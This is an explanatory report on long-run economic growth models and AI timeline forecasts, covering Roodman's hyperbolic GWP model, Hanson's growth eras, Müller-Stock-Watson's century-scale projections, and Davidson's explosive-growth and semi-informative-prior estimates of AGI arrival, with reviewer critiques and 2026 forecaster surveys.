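Kremer tested his model against population estimates going back a million years. For most of that time, larger populations did grow faster. He also compared regions that had lost contact with one another when the ice sheets melted and the seas rose, roughly 12,000 years ago. The Old World was the largest, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. When Europeans began to reach the other regions around 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

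The regional comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on the growth rates of ancient populations. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia, for instance, had more plants and animals suited to farming, which could have produced both a larger population and better technology.

### Adding the accidents of history

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the equation to GWP and added random shocks. He released the paper in June 2020 and posted it to a research archive in May 2026, with data that end in 2019. He preferred GWP to population because he thought it a better measure of the world's capacity to innovate. Informally, his model is:

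growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

Now y is GWP, and δ is a constant that accounts for depreciation, such as buildings wearing out. The shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and inventions. Their effects last, because an economy that shrinks in a plague has less capacity to innovate and grows more slowly afterwards.

Most earlier researchers fitted the curve directly to the data and did not report standard errors. Roodman borrowed a type of random process that financial analysts use to model prices. For any starting value, it gives a probability distribution for GWP at any later date, which suits a record whose first two figures are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are only nine years apart. He then found the parameters that made the observed history most probable.

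His preferred estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the world economy therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. An economy growing at 2% a year would grow at 2.9% after one doubling and 4.3% after two.

| Starting point of the simulation | Median year of explosion | Chance that GWP never explodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1527 | 1 in 100 million |
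| 2019 | 2047 (95% range: 2031 to 2063) | About 10⁻⁶⁹ |

"Explosion" here means that GWP becomes infinite. The random shocks can delay this by thousands of years. Among 20 simulated histories that began in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman had hoped the randomness would make explosion possible instead of inevitable, but it remained almost inevitable.

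The figure of 10⁻⁶⁹ holds only if the equation is right. Roodman points out that his simulations allow for random shocks and for errors in estimating the parameters, but not for the model having the wrong structure. The chance of a wrong structure is far higher than 1 in 10⁶⁹. The equation has to fail at some point, because infinite output is physically impossible.

### How many years are left

Leaving out shocks and depreciation gives a simple way to see where 2047 comes from. The solution for y implies that the time left before the explosion is 1/(B × s × y^B). Since s × y^B is the current growth rate:

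years to infinity = 1 / (B × growth rate)

At a growth rate of 3%, that is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The table also shows the result with B two standard errors lower and higher.

| Current growth rate | B = 0.45 | B = 0.55 | B = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 111 years | 91 years | 77 years |
| 3% | 74 years | 61 years | 51 years |
| 6.5% | 34 years | 28 years | 24 years |

Roodman's median date is 28 years after 2019. A world without shocks would already have had to be growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019 to explode then. GWP actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year, and even at that rate the shortcut gives about 50 years until the explosion.

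The model gives an earlier date because it calculates expected growth from the size of the economy, using a relationship estimated over 12,000 years. It treats the slow growth of recent decades as the result of chance and does not expect it to continue. A forecaster who thinks growth has slowed for lasting reasons, such as ageing populations, cannot include those reasons in the model.

This also means that further slow growth barely changes the forecast. Without shocks, the economy would have to grow by about 69% between 2019 and 2026 to stay on course for 2047. At 3% a year it would grow by 23%. Restarting the calculation from that smaller economy gives:

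28 × 1.23^(−0.55) ≈ 25 years

Seven years of growth at less than half the expected rate delay the explosion by only four years, from 2047 to 2051. Re-estimating B and s with the new data would delay it a little more, but a few recent figures have limited influence on a model fitted to the whole record.

### Surprises come in runs

Most of the historical GWP figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that Roodman simulated from 10,000 BCE. This is weaker evidence for his model than it may seem, because he estimated the model's parameters from those same figures, and because a history near the middle of the range at one date will usually be near the middle at the next.

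In a more demanding test, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. The actual GWP of 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these paths, so growth had been faster than the model predicted. He repeated this for other dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only earlier data. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one high percentile would not make another high one more likely.

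The results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile. If the model were correct, three such results in a row would occur somewhere among the 14 only about 1% of the time. The four results since 1990 were all low. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

Shocks that persist like this also make the estimates less certain. The model assumes that each shock is independent of the one before, but Farmer and Lafond found that this assumption fails for the costs of individual technologies, and had to allow for larger errors. If persistence left Roodman's data with only a quarter of the information he assumed, the standard error of B would double to 0.10, and a range of two standard errors either side would run from 0.35 to 0.75. At 3% growth, infinity would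 be between 44 and 95 years away. B would still be well above zero, so the finding that growth accelerated as the economy got larger would hold, but the forecast date would be much less precise.

### Guesswork in the early figures

The first figure in the series is $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars. Nobody measured population or income at the time, so this is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by $400 per person, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence.

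Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures historians widely use, admitted that their treatment of early periods was hypothetical. Roodman quotes their defence: "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates for later periods have some support from censuses taken in ancient Rome and China.

He starts in 10,000 BCE partly because the figures before then are even more conjectural. He also argues that estimating GWP before 1800 is easier than it sounds, because most people lived barely above subsistence and nearly all growth in output came from population growth. That is a reasonable defence of the $400, but it means most of his series is population data converted into dollars, so it isn't a separate check on the population data that von Foerster and Kremer used.

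A rough calculation shows how much these errors could matter. Suppose the economy took 5,000 years to double from its size in 10,000 BCE. The latest doubling took 19 years and began from an economy about 23,000 times as large. These two doublings alone are enough to estimate B:

B = ln(5,000 / 19) / ln(23,000) ≈ 0.55

A twofold error in the oldest growth rate changes the forecast only modestly. If the first doubling actually took 2,500 years, B falls to 0.49, and the time to infinity at 3% growth is 68 years instead of 61. If it took 10,000 years, B rises to 0.62 and the time falls to 54 years.

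But the same calculation gets Roodman's value of B from only the beginning and end of the 12,000-year record. A world that accelerated smoothly would give the same result as one that barely changed for millennia, jumped with farming, stagnated, and jumped again with industry. Only the figures in between can distinguish these histories, and many of them are guesses. If a historian filled a gap by assuming steady growth, a model fitted to those figures will reproduce that assumption.

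The ripples on Roodman's graph are also larger than they look. He gives two points on the straight line, $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion in 2046. Extending the line back puts GWP in 1820 at about $1.9 trillion, two and a half times his historical figure of $741 billion. A gap of that size looks small on a graph where the economy grows more than 40,000-fold, but in a forecast of the next 30 years it would separate an ordinary economy from an extraordinary one.

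### Growth without more people

The third part of Kremer's model stopped holding when birth rates fell. As people became richer, they stopped having enough children to push incomes back towards subsistence. A larger economy therefore no longer produces a faster-growing population, and the number of people who could have new ideas grows more slowly.

Roodman agrees that the failure of the population forecast should make anyone humble about predicting the human future. He replies that total output has slowed less than population, and that some earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. He accepts that some recent growth came from countries such as China catching up with richer ones, which can't continue indefinitely.

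Roodman's stronger reply is theoretical. In a standard economic model, doubling labour and capital doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. So when all three inputs grow in response to output, a larger economy can grow at a faster percentage rate. Roodman shows that such a model almost never produces steady growth unless the economist assumes that something, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

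This also partly answers another objection, that new ideas are getting harder to find. Research can yield less per dollar while the economy still accelerates, if the combined effect of all the inputs is strong enough. Roodman says this happens in his model under parameter values that are at least superficially plausible.

The usual forecast also rests on a long record. Output per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. World population growth slows from 1% to 0.7% a year by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection. Adding 1.7% and 0.7% gives 2.4%, and Roodman calls growth of 2.5% or less a reasonable inside view. At 2.5%, the world economy would double between 2019 and 2047, whereas in his equation it becomes infinite over the same period.

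Roodman replies that steady American growth lacks a good explanation. The economist Charles Jones has proposed that population growth is the most plausible source of steady economic growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in output per person hardly changed. Roodman therefore thinks the two centuries of steady growth could be a temporary departure from a longer acceleration, or the start of a slowdown.

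This is a fair criticism of extending the American trend, but it doesn't solve the problem with extending the longer one. Roodman's theoretical argument works when every input responds to output, and population no longer does. For growth to keep accelerating, something else has to produce the ideas that additional people used to provide. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a great increase in output. But a forecaster who expects this is relying mainly on an argument about what AI can do, because the growth of the Roman or medieval economy can't show whether machines will replace human researchers.

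### Infinity as a warning of instability

Roodman takes the projection of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. When the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, small differences become large ones. In the equation without shocks, an economy that starts 1% larger reaches infinity in about 0.55% less time, or about 66 years sooner over the 12,000 years from 10,000 BCE to 2047.

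The same feedback can work in reverse. If rising production destroys something it depends on, such as a natural resource, output could collapse. Roodman thinks the future could bring an economic expansion as dramatic as the industrial revolution, an environmental or technological disaster, or, more likely, some mixture of the two. The equation gives no probabilities for these outcomes, since his fitted version puts almost all the probability on output becoming infinite in a finite time, which is impossible.

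World population followed the same kind of curve for centuries. Its growth then slowed, without an explosion or a collapse, because families chose to have fewer children. Roodman allows that the economy could also shift to slower growth, but one finished case is not enough to estimate how likely that is.

Past acceleration also doesn't imply that growth will become infinite at some date. The demographer Ronald Lee, whose 1988 model influenced Kremer's, used a different formula to connect population and technology. In his model, growth can keep accelerating forever without becoming infinite at any finite time. Even if both formulas fit the past, the choice between them matters a great deal for a forecast that runs close to 2047.

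Roodman acknowledges that his model is not flexible enough to account fully for a change as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. Robin Hanson avoids that difficulty by treating farming and industry as separate eras, each with its own growth rate.

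## Growth forecasts from separate eras or from the last century

Robin Hanson's model allows for abrupt change by dividing history into eras. Output grows at a constant exponential rate within each era, and a new era begins when something that grows faster becomes large enough to dominate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of gross world product (GWP) going back to two million BCE, most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong. For the earliest dates, he used genetic evidence that the human population was about 10,000 two million years ago.

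The simplest version adds the eras together, so that industry is present from the start but too small to notice. Hanson preferred a version with an extra number, a, for each transition:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old economy and y that of the new one. If a is 1, this is a plain sum. A large a makes the switch sudden, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry.

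His revision of May 2000 gives these doubling times:

| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144 times |

To forecast the next era, Hanson assumes that it will be faster than industry by one of the same factors:

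6.3 years / 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks

6.3 years / 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks

The factor of 152 gives a doubling time of about two weeks. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes more cautiously that the record "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

### A forecast from two transitions

The three factors look consistent, but only two compare one rate of economic growth with another. The third compares the growth of early human economies with growth in the brain size of the largest animals, and Hanson admits these two are not directly comparable.

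Suppose the factors are a random sample from a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The two economic transitions alone then give a 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time of about 50 minutes to 12 years. Adding the brain comparison, which is based on fossil animals, narrows the interval to between three days and eight weeks, so most of the apparent precision comes from that comparison.

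No one has observed a world economy that doubles every 6.3 years. The rate comes from a model that treats the present as the middle of a long transition. In that model, the old and new eras' contributions were equal in 2020, so overall growth should have been the average of the two eras' rates, or just under 6% a year. GWP grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

Part of the gap comes from the data. DeLong (1998) multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to account for new kinds of goods, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year over two centuries. Even if new goods kept adding that much to growth, they would explain less than half of the gap.

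The plain sum gives a very different forecast. It needs four eras to fit the data, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The last two transitions shortened the doubling time by much smaller factors than the first, so the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 to 4 years. This is close to the range of one month to four years that Hanson gave in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998. The two versions have the same number of parameters and fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%.

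Hanson also fitted both versions to data up to 1900 and forecast growth over the next century. GWP grew by a factor of 37 in DeLong's figures, compared with predictions of 35 from the plain sum and 22 from Hanson's preferred version. One century is a short test, but it gives no reason to prefer the version that produces the forecast of a few weeks.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. If industry had lasted through as many doublings of gross world product as hunting or farming, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Using the number of doublings in brain size instead gives 2072. Counting doublings only after each era becomes dominant gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

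Two economic eras have ended so far. If eras end at a constant average rate, the chance of another ending within a century depends on whether the forecaster measures eras in doublings or in some other unit.

| Unit | Record | Chance of a new era within a century |
|---|---|---|
| Years since 2 million BCE | 2 transitions in 2 million years | 0.01% |
| Years since 10,000 BCE | 2 transitions in 12,000 years | 1.7% |
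| Doublings of GWP | 2 transitions in about 26 doublings | 34%, if GWP doubles every 19 years |

Hanson has a causal argument for the third row. In a larger economy, people may make more attempts to find a new way of growing, or may be able to use methods that don't work on a small scale. If he is right, counting years understates the chance of a transition, because most of those years had so little economic activity. The two transitions can't show whether he is right.

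Roodman points out that a chain of ever-faster eras would reach infinite output in a finite time, just as his own equation does. If output doubled every two weeks in the next era, and the era lasted nine doublings, it would be over in 18 weeks. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the sequence within a few decades of the next transition.

### A century of growth in 113 countries

Economists who project growth for climate policy usually use data from the industrial era. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses annual income per person from 1900 to 2017 for the 113 countries with at least 50 years of data and three million people, although no more than 52 of these have data for any year before 1950.

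They first smoothed out business cycles and other movements lasting less than about 15 years. This reduces a full 118-year record to 17 numbers. They then divided each country's income into two parts, measured in logarithms:

country's income = global trend + country's own gap

The global trend follows the average income of the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its growth rate can stay high or low for decades, but eventually returns towards a long-run average. The gap between each country's income and this trend also tends to close, but so slowly that half the gap remains after about 233 years for the typical country. Incomes in countries with similar histories, such as the former Soviet bloc, can move together.

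This is a form of partial pooling. Each country has its own rate of catching up and its own volatility, but the model pulls these towards values that are common among the others. To see what pooling contributed, Müller and colleagues repeated each country's forecast using only that country's data. In those forecasts, South Korea is more than six times as rich as the United States in a century, while the Central African Republic keeps getting poorer. In the joint model's forecasts, both countries move closer to the global trend, and the ranges are usually narrower.

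The forecast ranges are still wide. Müller and colleagues forecast that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next 100 years, with a two-thirds chance of between 1.1% and 3.0%. After 100 years, people would be about three times as rich at the lower rate and about 18 times as rich at the higher rate. For the United States over 50 years, the two-thirds range is 0.6% to 2.7% a year.

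Much of this uncertainty comes from one number, the typical size of long-lasting changes in the global growth rate. The data barely changed Müller and colleagues' estimate of it, from an assumed average of about 1.05 percentage points before fitting the model to a median of 1.13 afterwards. They also tried different assumptions.

| Assumed size of long-lasting changes | Median growth of the global trend over 100 years | Two-thirds range |
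|---|---|---|
| Half the original assumption | 1.97% | 1.34% to 2.64% |
| Original assumption | 1.87% | 0.92% to 2.72% |
| One and a half times the original | 1.75% | 0.53% to 2.88% |

Data from more countries can't settle this, because all countries share the same global trend. The 113 countries provide a lot of evidence about catching up, but only one history of the global growth rate.

### What the model can't foresee

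Müller and colleagues limit the typical size of long-lasting changes in global growth to at most 2 percentage points. Even at that limit, growth of 30% a year would be more than ten standard deviations above average, so its probability under the model is essentially zero.

That tiny probability follows from assuming that growth varies according to a bell curve and returns to a stable average, not from twentieth-century data. No era ended during that period, so the data contain no information about how often eras end.

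A rough historical comparison shows the danger. GWP growth first exceeded 0.3% a year around 1400. Suppose a forecaster at that time had used the same type of model as Müller and colleagues, centred on 0.3%, with changes as large relative to the average. Growth of 3% would have been about 16 standard deviations above the average, but growth passed 3% shortly after 1900.

The model did reasonably well within its own era. Müller and colleagues fitted it to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and checked its forecasts of countries' later positions relative to the global trend. In the 1977 test, 57% of countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their 20-year forecast range, when only 25% should have. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were better. The researchers had only six overlapping forecasts for checking the global trend, all from periods of ordinary growth.

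Experts asked about the rest of this century gave similar answers. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) report a median forecast of 2.1% annual growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They also used a statistical model, and both methods showed much more uncertainty than climate studies usually assume.

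The agreement with Müller and colleagues is less reassuring than it looks, because the survey gave its experts growth data only for 1900 to 2000. The survey began with a warm-up question about recent US growth and didn't mention the longer-run acceleration in growth or anything that might cause another. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

All the experts thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5% a year. But growth could accelerate late in the 90 years and still average less than that. If income per person grew by 2% a year for 85 years and 30% a year for the last five, the average would be 3.4%. That is about 1.2 standard deviations above the experts' median, well within their range. The survey had no questions about such a path, or about any outcome that an expert thought less than 10% likely.

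### Davidson's three stories

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, tried to decide how much weight to give each record. He defined explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30% a year and compared three "stories" about the period to 2100.

The standard story extrapolates the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries, which has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. The explosive story extrapolates the acceleration of gross world product (GWP) over the last 10,000 years. In the ignorance story, growth has risen greatly before for reasons that nobody fully understands, so forecasters shouldn't rule out another rise.

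Before considering theory, Davidson puts some weight on both the recent and the long growth record. He trusts the recent record more for near-term forecasts, because its data are better and closer to the present, and gives the long record more weight the further ahead he forecasts. This is sensible, since a century of steady growth is better evidence about the next decade than about whether the current era will last another hundred years.

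Models of the whole record have the important advantage of explaining why growth accelerated. Davidson thinks the feedback between population and new ideas probably played an important role, and cites Kremer's comparison of isolated regions as evidence, but he doubts that it explains everything. Most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change around the industrial revolution, and the ancient data are too poor to show clearly whether growth rose smoothly or in steps.

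His main objection to extending these models is that the feedback broke in rich countries around 1880, when higher output stopped leading to more children. He also objects that they give old data the same weight as recent data and don't account for how fast the economy is growing now. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. On that path, GWP would already be growing at about 7% a year.

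Davidson built an alternative model that keeps growth's historical tendency to accelerate but starts from the recent rate of about 3.5%. This delays the predicted explosive growth by about 40 years, to the 2080s. He prefers this version when relying on historical data alone.

A simple calculation also shows how sensitive the long trend is to its starting point. GWP growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE. It took about 6,400 years to increase tenfold, to 0.3%, and then only about 500 years to increase tenfold again. If the waiting time had shrunk by the same factor once more, growth would have reached 30% around 1940. Actual growth was far lower, so anyone using this trend has to explain why the next tenfold increase is late.

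The weakness Roodman identified in the standard story is that steady growth is hard to explain. In most models meant to explain it, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. If the value is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit, and if slightly lower, it fades away.

Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income. In the models he favours, each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last. Steady progress then requires an ever-growing number of researchers, so slower population growth eventually slows economic growth. In his version of the standard story, economic growth therefore declines over the century.

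He concludes that both stagnation and explosive growth are plausible. In his main text, he gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability of more than 10%. He gets this by multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report, he puts the overall probability at about 30%. He bases these figures mainly on his view of AI, because the historical record alone didn't persuade him that growth would accelerate again.

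The ignorance story is a good argument against treating explosive growth as impossible, but it can't determine whether the probability should be 1% or 30%. In Hanson's data, the chance of another era ranged from 0.01% to 34%, depending only on the unit used to count opportunities for change. Someone who argues that growth has changed before still needs a reason to choose one unit over another.

### What to watch for

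The models use overlapping data but count very different things, so a large dataset can contain few independent examples of the event that matters most.

| Model or survey | Period | Unit of data | Independent episodes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, whole record | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | GWP at irregular dates | One world history, with two major accelerations | Median date of 2043 for growth above 30% and 2047 for infinite output |
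| Hanson, preferred version | 2 million BCE to 2000 | GWP at 54 dates | Two economic transitions | A new era, perhaps this century, with a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Müller and colleagues | 1900 to 2017 | Income per person in 113 countries | One global trend and no change of era | 2.0% a year per person for 100 years, with a two-thirds range of 1.1% to 3.0% |
| Christensen and colleagues | Experts given data for 1900 to 2000 | Individual forecasts | No change of era | 2.1% a year per person to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points |
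| Davidson, anchored version | Long record, starting from recent growth | Changes in GWP growth | The same history as Roodman's | Growth above 30% in the 2080s |

World growth around mid-century should make it possible to tell some of these forecasts apart. Starting from 3% growth today, Roodman's equation reaches 6% in about 30 years and 30% after another 24. Hanson's preferred version also implies growth of 6% to 7% by 2050, even without a new era, because the industrial transition would still be under way. Müller and colleagues' median forecast, with slow population growth added, implies total growth of less than 3%.

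If world growth stayed near 6% for a decade without a large group of poor countries catching up, forecasts based only on the last century would look much too narrow. Growth of 2% or 3% through the 2050s would be strong evidence against Roodman's equation and Hanson's preferred version. It would be weaker evidence against Hanson's plain sum, in which the industrial economy doubles only every 15 years until another era begins.

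The speed of any acceleration would help to distinguish Roodman's smooth curve from Hanson's eras. On the smooth curve, growth would take years to rise through 8%, 10% and 15%. In Hanson's illustration of a new era, annual figures for gross world product would give almost no warning. The effect on growth is barely visible in 2040, but by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

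Individual industries might give more warning. The number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years or so from about 1750, when GWP took around a century to double. Davidson similarly expects explosive growth to appear in part of the economy before it affects the total. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who checked US data up to 2014 for signs that information technology was leading to explosive growth. Five of Nordhaus's seven tests pointed against it, and the other two suggested it was about a century away.

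Those data end before the recent boom in AI. According to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026), Nvidia's revenue rose by 106% in a year. But many small industries grow quickly without changing the growth of the whole economy. Rapid growth spreading to industries that make up a large share of output would be a stronger sign, especially in an already rich country. China grew by about 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, but much of that came from adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

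## Forecasting when advanced AI arrives and what it does to growth

Davidson's probability of explosive growth depended on both the arrival of advanced AI and its effect on the economy, and forecasting each requires different precedents. The time researchers took to reach other ambitious goals is evidence about when advanced AI might arrive. Its effect on growth also depends on how businesses use it, and one precedent for that is electricity, which factories took decades to use well.

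### Counting years of failure

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 from very little information. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth founded the field of AI, and has since received only yearly reports on how much research was going on and whether AGI existed yet. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work.

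He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record. After m failures in a row, the chance of success next year is 1/(m + 2). By 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was:

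65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule gives the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten, although ambitious research almost never succeeds that quickly. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, and using monthly trials raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

Davidson's remedy is to add more imaginary failures. If there are β of them, the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability, is 1/(1 + β). The fractions cancel as before, so after m failed years the chance of success within the next n years is:

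n / (β + m + n)

The last column below applies the formula to a forecaster in 2026, who has seen six more years of failure.

| First-trial probability | β | Chance of AGI, 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI, 2026 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, an observer in 1956 would have given even odds that AGI would take more than 299 years, so the 64 years of failure that followed were not very surprising. They lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364. In this framework, anyone who gives AGI by 2036 a very low probability must have thought it extremely difficult from the start.

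Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method clearly but mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would imply a 15% chance by then.

### Four reference classes for AGI

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability. He picked them because he could get a rough number from each, and he doesn't claim they are the most relevant.

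| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000, with a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 | Most |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | About ten projects, of which he expects few to succeed within a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
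| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two past cases | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' data on how long they take to resolve | About 1/170 | Least |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data but are the least like AGI. Scientific fields trying to build something are a closer match, but Davidson's list of 11 includes only successes. Taken at face value, the median of 75 years implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. His cautious estimate of 1/300 allows for fields that failed, but the size of that correction is a guess without a list of failures.

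He settled on 1/300 as his central estimate without using a formula to combine the four classes. He thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three either way, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.6% and 8.9%.

The forecast also depends on the number of imaginary successes. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, suggested tying this number to the reference classes. If a class closely resembles AGI and its members took similar amounts of time, a forecaster can be more confident about the first-trial probability and should use more imaginary successes. If the classes disagree, the forecaster should use fewer. With half an imaginary success instead of one, each real failure counts twice as much. Partial pooling uses the spread between classes in a similar way.

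### Counting research instead of years

Calendar years may be the wrong unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research as a trial. He set the first-trial probability as if research would grow by 4.3% a year, then assumed it had actually grown by 11%. At that rate, each calendar year contains as many trials as about 2.5 years at the slower rate. The 64 past years count as about 159, and the next 16 as about 40:

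40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

This doubles the original 4%. Another version uses growth in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, which has been even faster. It gives 15%, partly because Davidson put half the weight on a later starting date, when enough computing power to run a human brain first became affordable.

For his overall estimate, he gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each had predicted the failure to build AGI so far. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he considered plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

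Past failure is only weak evidence that AGI is impossible. In one test, Davidson started with a 20% probability that it is impossible. If AGI was possible and had a 1/300 chance of being achieved on the first trial, there was still an 82% chance that the first 64 trials would all fail, so those failures raised the probability of impossibility only to 23%.

### What the reviewers questioned

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern called Davidson's report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. His main objection was to using a single probability, since someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both say 50%. Halpern preferred a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and a decision rule that limits regret.

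Davidson replied with an example in which the choice of decision rule matters. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to five forecasts, only one of which expects AGI soon. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. The average value of preparing is 3/5, so a planner who maximises the average won't prepare. But not preparing is worse by 2 if AGI is near, while preparing is worse by only 1 if it is far away, so a planner who wants to limit the largest possible regret will prepare. Given only an overall probability of 8%, this planner wouldn't know that one of the forecasts expected AGI soon.

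Halpern also thought Davidson should pay more attention to breakthroughs that must happen in order. Davidson had tried some models of this kind. If three independent tasks remain, and each has Laplace's 20% chance of success by 2036, the chance of completing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But an advance on one task may help with the others. When Davidson treated the number of remaining steps as uncertain, the results after a few decades were within a factor of two of his original ones.

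Robin Hanson begins his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by distinguishing papers that state their assumptions at the start from those that make readers search for them. Davidson's summary says that the first-trial probability matters most, but his detailed reasons for choosing it are in separate documents.

A more serious limitation is that the method excludes evidence about what AI can do. Davidson acknowledged this in 2021 and thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It could now make them too low. Rerunning his calendar-year formula in 2026 gives a 1/370 chance of success in the next year, down from 1/364, however much AI has improved since.

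Davidson intended the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust. To raise the 2.6% in the table to 50%, they would need evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Another Open Philanthropy forecast started from causes, estimating how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that its median was about 30 years away. According to Epoch AI, the median of Davidson's forecast is after 2100.

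### Forecasts and capabilities in 2026

Experts now give AGI a much higher probability than Davidson did, even on a demanding definition. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, their median date is 2050. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, compared with about 11% in Davidson's central forecast.

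Metaculus users expected AGI sooner, but their questions have different criteria. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a narrower forecast about AI that can build its successor without human involvement. The Decoder reported his estimate in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's experts | AGI as FRI defines it | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
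| FRI's superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
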